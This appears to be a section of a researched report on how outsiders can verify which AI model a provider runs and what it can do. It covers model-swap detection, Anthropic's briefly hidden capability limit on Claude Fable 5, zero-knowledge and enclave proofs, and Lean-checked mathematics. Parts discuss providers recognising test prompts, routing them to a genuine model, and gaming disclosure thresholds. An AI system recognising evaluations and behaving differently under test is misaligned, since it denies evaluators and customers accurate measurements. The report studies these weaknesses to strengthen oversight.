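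The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues works with text alone. They search for prompts on which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness at its minimum, an unchanged model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other, but even a slight change in the weights tends to break the tie. Over 23 days, eight of 53 monitored services had lasting changes. Together AI's change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers found no usable prompts for about a fifth of the services they searched, so the method can't cover every service.

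A relay, a reseller that passes requests on to other companies' models, can charge buyers for an expensive model and run a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this by repeatedly asking a model to pick a letter, number or colour, since models differ in which answers they give most often. Once the tester has stored reference answers, an audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Its detection rate was high across 240 possible swaps among 16 models. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions, to the tools that an AI agent chooses.

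A dishonest provider can defeat many of these tests by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses queries designed to blend in with ordinary traffic, but the tester has to run an authentic copy of the model, so the method can't be used on closed models.

An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. Miao and colleagues found that for some models, a small change to the settings set off their test even though the relay was running the right model. And for a closed model, the outsider's reference is whatever the API returned on the first day of monitoring. If the developer had already released a different snapshot from the one it evaluated, the monitor would not detect the mismatch.

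Narrow changes are the hardest to detect. For example, a filter that activates only on questions about chip design will not affect a request to pick a colour, so testing with that request will not detect the filter.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. The two products share the same weights but have different safeguards. When Fable's filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

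Anthropic treated requests for help with building frontier language models differently. Fable itself would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. In the original passage of the system card, which Willison (2026) preserved, Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

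At that rate, 250 requests drawn at random from real traffic would have about a 93% chance of including no request affected by the limit. If Fable did badly at designing a system for training large models, even evaluators looking for the limit could not have told whether it lacked the skill or Anthropic had held it back. They also couldn't have excluded the affected answers, because nothing marked them. The limit covered how far AI can speed up its own development, a subject on which independent measurements matter a great deal.

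Anthropic imposed the restriction because it was concerned about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it said in the card that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would stop those most willing to break the rules. A hidden limit is probably also harder to get around, since a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it works. But hiding the limit also misleads customers who pay for the answers and researchers who publish scores.

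Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Anthropic reversed course the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its filters.

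Anthropic kept the restriction in its revised system card of 11 June, but requests that triggered it would now go to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards. Silicon Canals reported that API customers would get an explicit reason for a refusal. Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change, but wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the change did not fully repair the broken trust. Customers had learned about the limit only because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and they would have had little chance of discovering a similar limit that a developer kept secret.

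Even visible filters made Fable 5 hard to score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several testing groups handled them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. When it counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

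The higher GPQA score measures what a customer gets from the two models together, and the lower one measures what Fable will do alone. Neither score measures how well the underlying model knows science. That would have required testing Mythos 5, which independent testers could not access.

Anthropic said its safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but benchmarks contain far more advanced science than ordinary use does. Artificial Analysis found that Opus replaced Fable on about 8% of its tasks, and Fable refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log, so evaluators who read only the answers could have credited Fable with Opus's work. ARC Prize, which keeps its test questions private, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days.

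Anthropic loosened the filters when it released new models in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. A score measured with filters on therefore needs a date and a description of the filters, as well as the name of the model snapshot.

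### Contracts that discourage outside tests

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere, which was among the highest scorers on disclosure, explicitly prohibited using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader clauses against using their services to develop competing products.

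Grouping these two kinds of clause together probably overstates how many developers object to independent tests. Epoch AI, METR and others regularly publish scores for models from companies with competing-product clauses. But the clauses let the developer decide what counts as a violation, which may discourage researchers from publishing unwelcome results. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

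Developers have a legitimate interest in stopping rivals from collecting a model's answers in bulk and training their own models on them. Anthropic says it has caught people doing this on a large scale. A big benchmark run may look much the same to the developer as an attempt to copy the model.

Researchers have proposed a safe harbour, a promise that a company will not ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. Companies and the US Department of Justice already offer such protections to people who look for security holes in ordinary software. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates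 signed an open letter asking for the same protections in AI.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators create a narrower version covering benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period. Barring commercial aims would help keep out rivals looking for training data, but it might also exclude companies such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which do much of the independent testing that customers read.

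### Deciding which changes a company must disclose

Permission to test does not tell anyone when a new test is due. Rules such as the EU's AI Act attach duties to "substantial" or "material" changes, mostly without defining them in terms of what the system does. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers, with example thresholds that they leave for regulators to settle:

- A capability trigger applies when an update moves benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly changes what the system refuses to do, or adds a dangerous ability. The company must then evaluate the system again in full.
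- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set limit. The company must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the company changes a system prompt, filter, routing rule, tool or similar part. It must then record the change in a log within a fixed period.

Logging component changes matters because many changes don't alter the model's weights. If a company tightened a filter and its model's scores fell, a dated log entry would give evaluators a likely explanation. A log entry would not have solved the problem with Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed the limit in general terms, but evaluators needed to know which answers it had affected, and that requires a notice with each response.

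Companies will object to the cost and to losing the freedom to fix things quickly. They could publish only the date and type of each change, so that attackers don't learn the details of their filters.

Abraham and Bucknall accept that companies could game any fixed threshold. A developer could adjust an update until its results on the known prompts stayed within the limits, while the system's behaviour changed elsewhere. Regulators could make this harder, but not impossible, by regularly replacing the prompts or letting approved outsiders use unpublished ones. The component trigger is simpler to evade, because only the company knows when it has edited a prompt or a filter. Outsiders would learn of an unreported edit only if it changed the answers enough for a statistical test to detect.

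## Cryptographic and hardware proof of which model was run

A content hash like Replicate's identifies a set of files, but customers still have to trust that the company ran those files. A developer can reduce the need for trust by attaching a mathematical proof to the model's answers, or by running the model on a chip that signs a record of its software.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

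Suppose the developer of Model M wants to prove that M scored 80% on benchmark B without revealing M's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. Nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same fingerprint, so the developer can't swap the model later without anyone noticing. The developer can also mix secret random numbers into the fingerprint so that outsiders can't use it to test guesses about the weights.

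The developer then needs zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Here the statement is that the committed weights, given a certain question, produce a certain answer. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights of the 1 March snapshot, along with the rules for running it, such as the system prompt, the length limit and the method of choosing each token.
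2. The evaluator publishes the 500 questions and the scoring program.
3. The developer runs the snapshot on the questions and publishes the answers, with a proof for each.
4. Anyone who doubts the score checks the proofs against the commitment, runs the scoring program and counts 400 correct answers.
5. Months later, a customer receives an answer from M and asks for a proof. If it passes against the same commitment, the weights that answered the customer are the ones that scored 80%.

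None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study gave outsiders a way to make that last connection.

| | Benchmark test | Customer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Commitment, rules for running the model, questions, answers, proofs and score | Commitment and rules for running the model |
| Shared by developer and customer | Nothing further | Question, answer and proof |
| Secret | Weights and intermediate calculations | Weights and intermediate calculations |
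| What the verifier checks | Each answer follows from its question and the committed weights, and the scoring program marks 400 as correct | The answer follows from the question and the same committed weights |

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated the testing half of this scheme on a sample of real models. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The team packaged the proofs for a whole dataset into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. Since then, much of the work has gone into making such proofs practical for large language models.

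### How to check a calculation without repeating it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer says that multiplying table A by table B gives table C, and each has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 5,000³, or 125 billion, multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a random column of 5,000 numbers, r, and check whether

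A(Br) = Cr

This takes only 75 million multiplications. If C is correct, the two sides always agree. Solberg's (2026) proof system in *Sable* works with remainders after division by a prime number of about two billion. With random numbers from that range, a C with even one wrong entry would pass at most about once in two billion tries.

In a real proof the verifier can't do this directly, because the tables include the secret weights. Instead, the developer commits to the tables and reveals random combinations of their entries, which the verifier checks against one another and against the commitments. The random choices come from a hash of everything the developer has already sent, so the developer can't pick convenient ones. According to Solberg's analysis, a false statement has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing on each attempt.

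To make a proof zero-knowledge, the developer also has to mask the revealed values. Sable doesn't do this, so every proof leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the entire model. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

### What the proofs cost

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. That changed on 2 November, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

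FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, produces proofs at about 110 tokens per second. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only team to have proved this model's output before FlashProve needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, although differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

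It reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a single request runs at about 17 tokens per second. At that rate, a request of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, takes about a minute. That limit is too low for a model that reasons at length before answering.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
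| Proving time on one GPU | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in under four minutes | One sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Time to check one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Solberg estimates that Sable's proof cost 6.4 cents. If M were the size of Qwen2.5-32B and used 4,096 tokens per task, proving all 500 answers would cost about $32, take one GPU just under 13 hours, and produce about 66 GiB of proofs. A developer could easily afford that for a launch announcement, but not for every answer it sells. The strongest commercial models are probably much larger, and they may write many more tokens on hard tasks.

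FlashProve's proofs cover less than the press reports suggest. Constantin wrote that each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it. But Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, explains that by default a proof covers only the single most likely next token after a given text. That would suit a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which chatbots usually use to choose among likely tokens, and it wouldn't detect that the company had cut a reply short. Sable checks the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where it stops.

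A proof system can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Claude to help build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, they proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

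Anthropic released the code and described the work as "intermediate progress". According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory had plans to deploy FlashProve. Developers have their own reason to want such proofs, which *AViD Workshop 2026* points out could help a company detect an insider or attacker who tampers with its models.

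Companies also make claims about proof systems that outsiders can't check. In August 2026 the startup Attestable reported proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, as of 12 August outsiders could not re-run the test, and Attestable had not said which proof system it used.

### The proved model may differ from the one on sale

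These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic. Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. The rounding can depend on the software and on how many requests the chip is handling at once, and if this changes one token, everything after it can change too. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a whole-number version that always gives the same result.

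The replacement behaves slightly differently. For FlashProve, the most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, it differed at 13.7% of positions. The effect on benchmark scores can be small. For two newer Qwen3 models, Solberg found that the replacements scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

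For M, the developer would therefore be proving the score of a close copy. It could sell that copy to customers, but they might notice the loss in quality. If it sold the original, it would often be unable to prove a customer's reply exactly. If the two versions disagreed at 6.8% of positions, and each position were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match exactly. The real share may well be higher, because a model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to Wikipedia's. FlashProve's looser standard avoids most of these false alarms, but it would presumably also pass some replies from a similar model.

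*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove which model produced a commercial service's replies without changing how the company runs its models. The design allows for ordinary floating-point formats and random sampling, and is meant to keep system prompts and hidden reasoning secret. In calibration tests on five models, it never rejected a genuine calculation. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, and there is not yet a complete mathematical argument that this version hides everything it should.

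### Checking a random sample

A company doesn't have to prove every answer to deter cheating. Suppose it secretly sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model. A single random check has a 99% chance of missing this, and 300 independent checks all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one substitution is therefore

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends on the share of substituted answers and hardly at all on the total number of answers. At FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, 300 proofs use as much computation as 21,600 ordinary answers of the same length. For a service that gives a million answers a day, running that many proofs daily adds about 2% to its computation.

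Rare substitutions take many more checks to catch. To be 95% confident of catching one, an auditor needs a number of checks equal to about three divided by the share of altered answers, so about 3,000 if the share is 0.1%. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and at that rate an auditor would need about 10,000 checks. If 300 checks find no substitutions, the share is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero.

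Sampling also works for benchmark scores. If the developer had invented 25 of M's 500 answers, enough to add five points, an auditor who demanded proofs for 60 random answers would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one invented answer.

This works only if the company doesn't know in advance which answers the auditor will choose. The company could publish a daily commitment to its log of questions and answers, and the auditor could then pick entries at random. The auditor would have to treat a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the company could decline to prove the substituted answers. FlashProve fits this arrangement fairly well because it produces proofs after the model has answered.

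*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also applies sampling inside a single calculation. The company commits to a record of every intermediate step, and the verifier inspects randomly chosen paths through it. In tests that included Llama-2-7B, this cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds, but a sample can miss a small change that a full proof would catch.

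*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes another method that needs little computation, in which the company sends a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values along with its answer. The verifier needs its own copy of the model to check the fingerprint, so only a trusted auditor could do this for a closed model.

### Letting the chip sign for what it ran

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs software even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software in it and signs the hash with a secret key the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public certificates.

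To prove M's score this way, the developer and an auditor would agree on a program that loads the weights, compares them with the published commitment, runs benchmark B and prints the result. The auditor would then check that the signed hash matches that program. The chip doesn't have to do the heavy computation that a cryptographic proof requires, and the model can use its usual arithmetic. The program can also include the filters and tools that customers get, which a proof about the weights alone would leave out.

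*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety benchmarks in enclaves, so that auditors and users can verify the results while the model and data stay confidential. It acknowledges that everyone still depends on the hardware provider. A flaw in the chip, or a leak of the manufacturer's keys, could let someone forge a result.

Verifiers also have to consider who controls the machine, since it may well be the developer they are checking. According to noze, Nvidia's promised protection for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on enclaves, such as BadRAM, which exploits the way a processor addresses its memory. And somebody has to read the agreed program, because the signature identifies the software but doesn't show that it counts correctly.

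A business choosing between two chatbots would probably accept Nvidia's signature as evidence of which model was run. A government checking a developer in a rival country might not, because that developer could have skilled engineers and unlimited time to tamper with the chip. A cryptographic proof would suit that government better because it requires no trust in the hardware.

### Keeping the test secret from the developer

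A developer wants to hide its weights, but an evaluator often wants to hide the questions too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give a formal definition of the conflict. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

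P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs information that the other wants to hide. An evaluator might want to inspect the model's internal calculations, but these could help a thief reconstruct the model. The developer might want to watch the evaluator's activity to make sure it stays within the agreed limits, but would then see the test questions.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals protect only the developer. Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's own API and have to trust that nobody keeps them. Some developers offer not to retain data, but evaluators can't verify that they don't. For this reason, ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning benchmark and held back the fully private one.

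Keeping test methods secret can matter as much as keeping the questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which car software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and switched the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it has little need to detect one.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't keep the test questions secret from the developer, because the developer has to run the model on them to produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues point out that South and colleagues' scheme assumes the developer can see the whole audit. If the developer commits to its weights before the evaluator reveals the questions, it can't train that version of the model on them. It could still train the next version on them, so the evaluator would need new questions each time.

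An enclave can hide each side's secrets from the other. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a "clean room" where the auditor brings the test data and code, and the laboratory brings its weights and the software that runs them. The weights never leave the enclave, and the auditor gets only the results of a computation both sides approved. Tinfoil worked on this with Alejandro Tlaie of the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, who wanted to examine more than a model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need access to models' internal workings, and recommend combining enclaves with physical safeguards and contracts.

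An auditor's program could send out parts of the weights disguised as results, so the laboratory has good reason to read the code before approving it. But reading the code shows the laboratory how the test works, even if it never sees the questions. A neutral third party could review the code for both sides, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest such a trusted intermediary, but developers would have to give up some control.

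Keeping tests secret can also limit how much a developer helps the auditors. After an early outside audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more information and access. That seems right for general advice about a model, but less so for spotting a mistake in a test that the developer can't see.

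### What a valid proof leaves open

Every proof would still pass if M had memorised the answers to benchmark B in training, or if the questions were faulty or had little to do with customers' work.

A developer could also commit to ten variants of M, test them all and publish proofs only for the best one. A public register of commitments would at least let readers ask about the other nine. With random sampling, a developer could similarly repeat the test until it got a lucky score. Sable derives its random choices partly from a number that the verifier supplies, so the developer can't choose them. Solberg warns that a company could still refuse verification requests until it gets a number it likes, and suggests counting the refusals.

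Proofs about the weights do not automatically cover the rest of the product. In Sable, the customer has to see the entire input, including any system prompt, so a company can't secretly add instructions. Many companies keep their system prompts private and would resist disclosing them. If M searches the web during a test, a proof can show how M responded to the pages it received, but not that those pages came from the web.

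The proof does not cover the comparison with people. The developer could prove that M answered 400 of 500 questions correctly, but the specialists' average of 71% would still depend on ordinary records of who they were, how long they worked and who marked their answers.

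## Results that outsiders can check for themselves

Some capability claims are about a model's output, such as a mathematical proof, the answer to a puzzle or a forecast. Outsiders can examine that output without having access to the model or trusting its developer.

### How a computer checks a proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of them, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error.

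"Unformalized" means that nobody had translated the result into Lean, the proof language that FlashProve's developers used. A mathematician or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Lean breaks the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, rejecting the proof if any step fails. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without reading it, even if it came from a model that often makes things up.

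Running the check can be hard. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes what happened when Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory on the 13-million-line proof. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Kernels, the programs that check the proofs, can also have bugs. In 2026, Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, meaning that it could accept a false proof. Running a proof through several independently written kernels reduces that risk.

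A bigger difficulty is that the kernel checks only the theorem in the code, so a person has to check that it matches the theorem in the developer's press release. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for any n of 3 or more, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little damage, because a false statement has no valid proof and the kernel would reject any attempt.

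Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous. The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version, which requires the sum of the primes minus the target to be zero instead of requiring them to add up to the target. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 comes out as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this condition for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, which was valid even though the statement it proved was nearly worthless. With ordinary integers, the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 targets tested.

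A Lean expert could probably spot that trick in a short statement, but some statements are enormous. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against errors like the one in the Goldbach example.

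According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

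### The Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Finding such a proof is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which Jaffe and Witten wrote the official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. The other half, which concerns a minimum energy called the mass gap, was still open in late November 2026.

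OpenAI's model proved the first half. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the result on 26 October, described this and two other sets of results as "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The Yang–Mills group was a committee of five, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross and including Arthur Jaffe.

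A computer could confirm that the proof was valid. The committee compared the definitions and problem statement in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and with OpenAI's version of the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that this comparison revealed that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

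The committee withheld the proof while it worked, so other people could not check it. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. Withholding it caused a good deal of controversy, and they accept that both sides had good arguments. They argue that the weak theorem shows why experts should look at such material for a short, fixed period before release. It does show that the proof needed expert readers, but those experts could also have read it after publication, alongside everyone else. On 25 November the committee released all the remaining material it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems. It said it would not delay further releases until physicists had discussed a common policy.

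Douglas and colleagues also complained that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof checker cannot settle this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas. Credit is partly a matter of fairness to the people who did that work, but it also affects what readers can conclude about the model from the proof. Combining known methods to finish a construction is a different ability from inventing the methods, and someone has to read the earlier papers to judge which the model did.

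### Old seeds and old solutions

Much of the internet's security relies on elliptic curves, a kind of equation, and the US government published a standard set of them in 2000. Engineers had derived each curve from a number called a seed, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explaining where it came from. So some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found one that gave a curve it could secretly break. According to one story, an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

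On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that its model had found the real origin. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, and he checked the claim by writing his own version of the procedure. As Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains, it takes only a few steps:

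1. Start the generator with a time, written as the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970.
2. Take 20 bytes of output as a candidate seed.
3. Derive a curve from the candidate, and reject the candidate if the curve is unsuitable.
4. Repeat with the next 20 bytes.

If the generator starts with 871696354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, its 1,842nd candidate is the published seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves. A coincidence is practically impossible. Trying 10,000 candidates for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years would produce about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance that any of those candidates would match a given seed by luck is less than one in 10³⁶.

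Valsorda could not explain why the government published only about half of the valid seeds that the procedure gives, and nobody else has found a good reason. But he could put an upper limit on how many options the NSA had. Even if it had been free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it would have had only about a billion options. The best-known proposal for how it could have planted a weakness requires about 10²¹.

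Valsorda's check confirmed where the seeds came from, but it could not confirm that Claude had worked this out, or that it had taken less than half an hour, as Anthropic reported. Valsorda credits ten Anthropic employees by name. An outsider would need the record of Claude's work and the instructions it received to find out how much they contributed.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems from the hundreds left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks these problems, objected that "open" on his site only meant that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted his post.

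The solutions were correct, and finding them was useful to Bloom. The mistake was calling the problems "unsolved", and checking the mathematics would not have revealed it. Models have since proved theorems that really were open, so the episode doesn't show what they can do now, but a claim of novelty is still hard to check. One old paper can refute it, and a search can miss that paper. Valsorda had made novelty easier to check for the seeds, because he fixed the puzzle and the target numbers in public when he announced the bounty, and nobody had claimed the bounty.

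### Forecasts made before the outcome

Forecasting contests avoid one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks, because the answers can't be in a model's training data if the events haven't happened yet. Each entrant gives a probability for an event, and the organiser records it with a date before the outcome is known.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs several such contests. Its Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. Wilson calls this a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals had led by 20 points in spring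 2025.

Metaculus normally compares two forecasters on a logarithmic scale. If one gave probability p to what actually happened and the other gave it q, the first leads by

100 × ln(p/q)

On that scale, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots (55% instead of 45%, for example). A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more, which is too small to matter.

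The organiser's record also has to include the bad forecasts. If 1,024 bots guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, on average one will get all ten right, and its owner could advertise a perfect record. In a public contest, readers can see how many others entered. Luck still helps decide who comes first in a large field, so the comparison between teams is better evidence that AI has caught up with good human forecasters than the two top places in the Cup are.

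Neither result isolates the ability of a particular model. A bot usually combines a language model with search tools and other software, and a dated forecast does not show whether the bot's owner adjusted the number by hand.

### Cryptographic weaknesses that the developers kept secret

Attacks on codes can be among the easiest results to check. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a faster attack on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders have to check the two in different ways. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the attack program and let anyone confirm that it recovers secret keys and forges signatures.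 The AES attack only makes a very long calculation somewhat shorter, so experts have to check the reasoning behind it.

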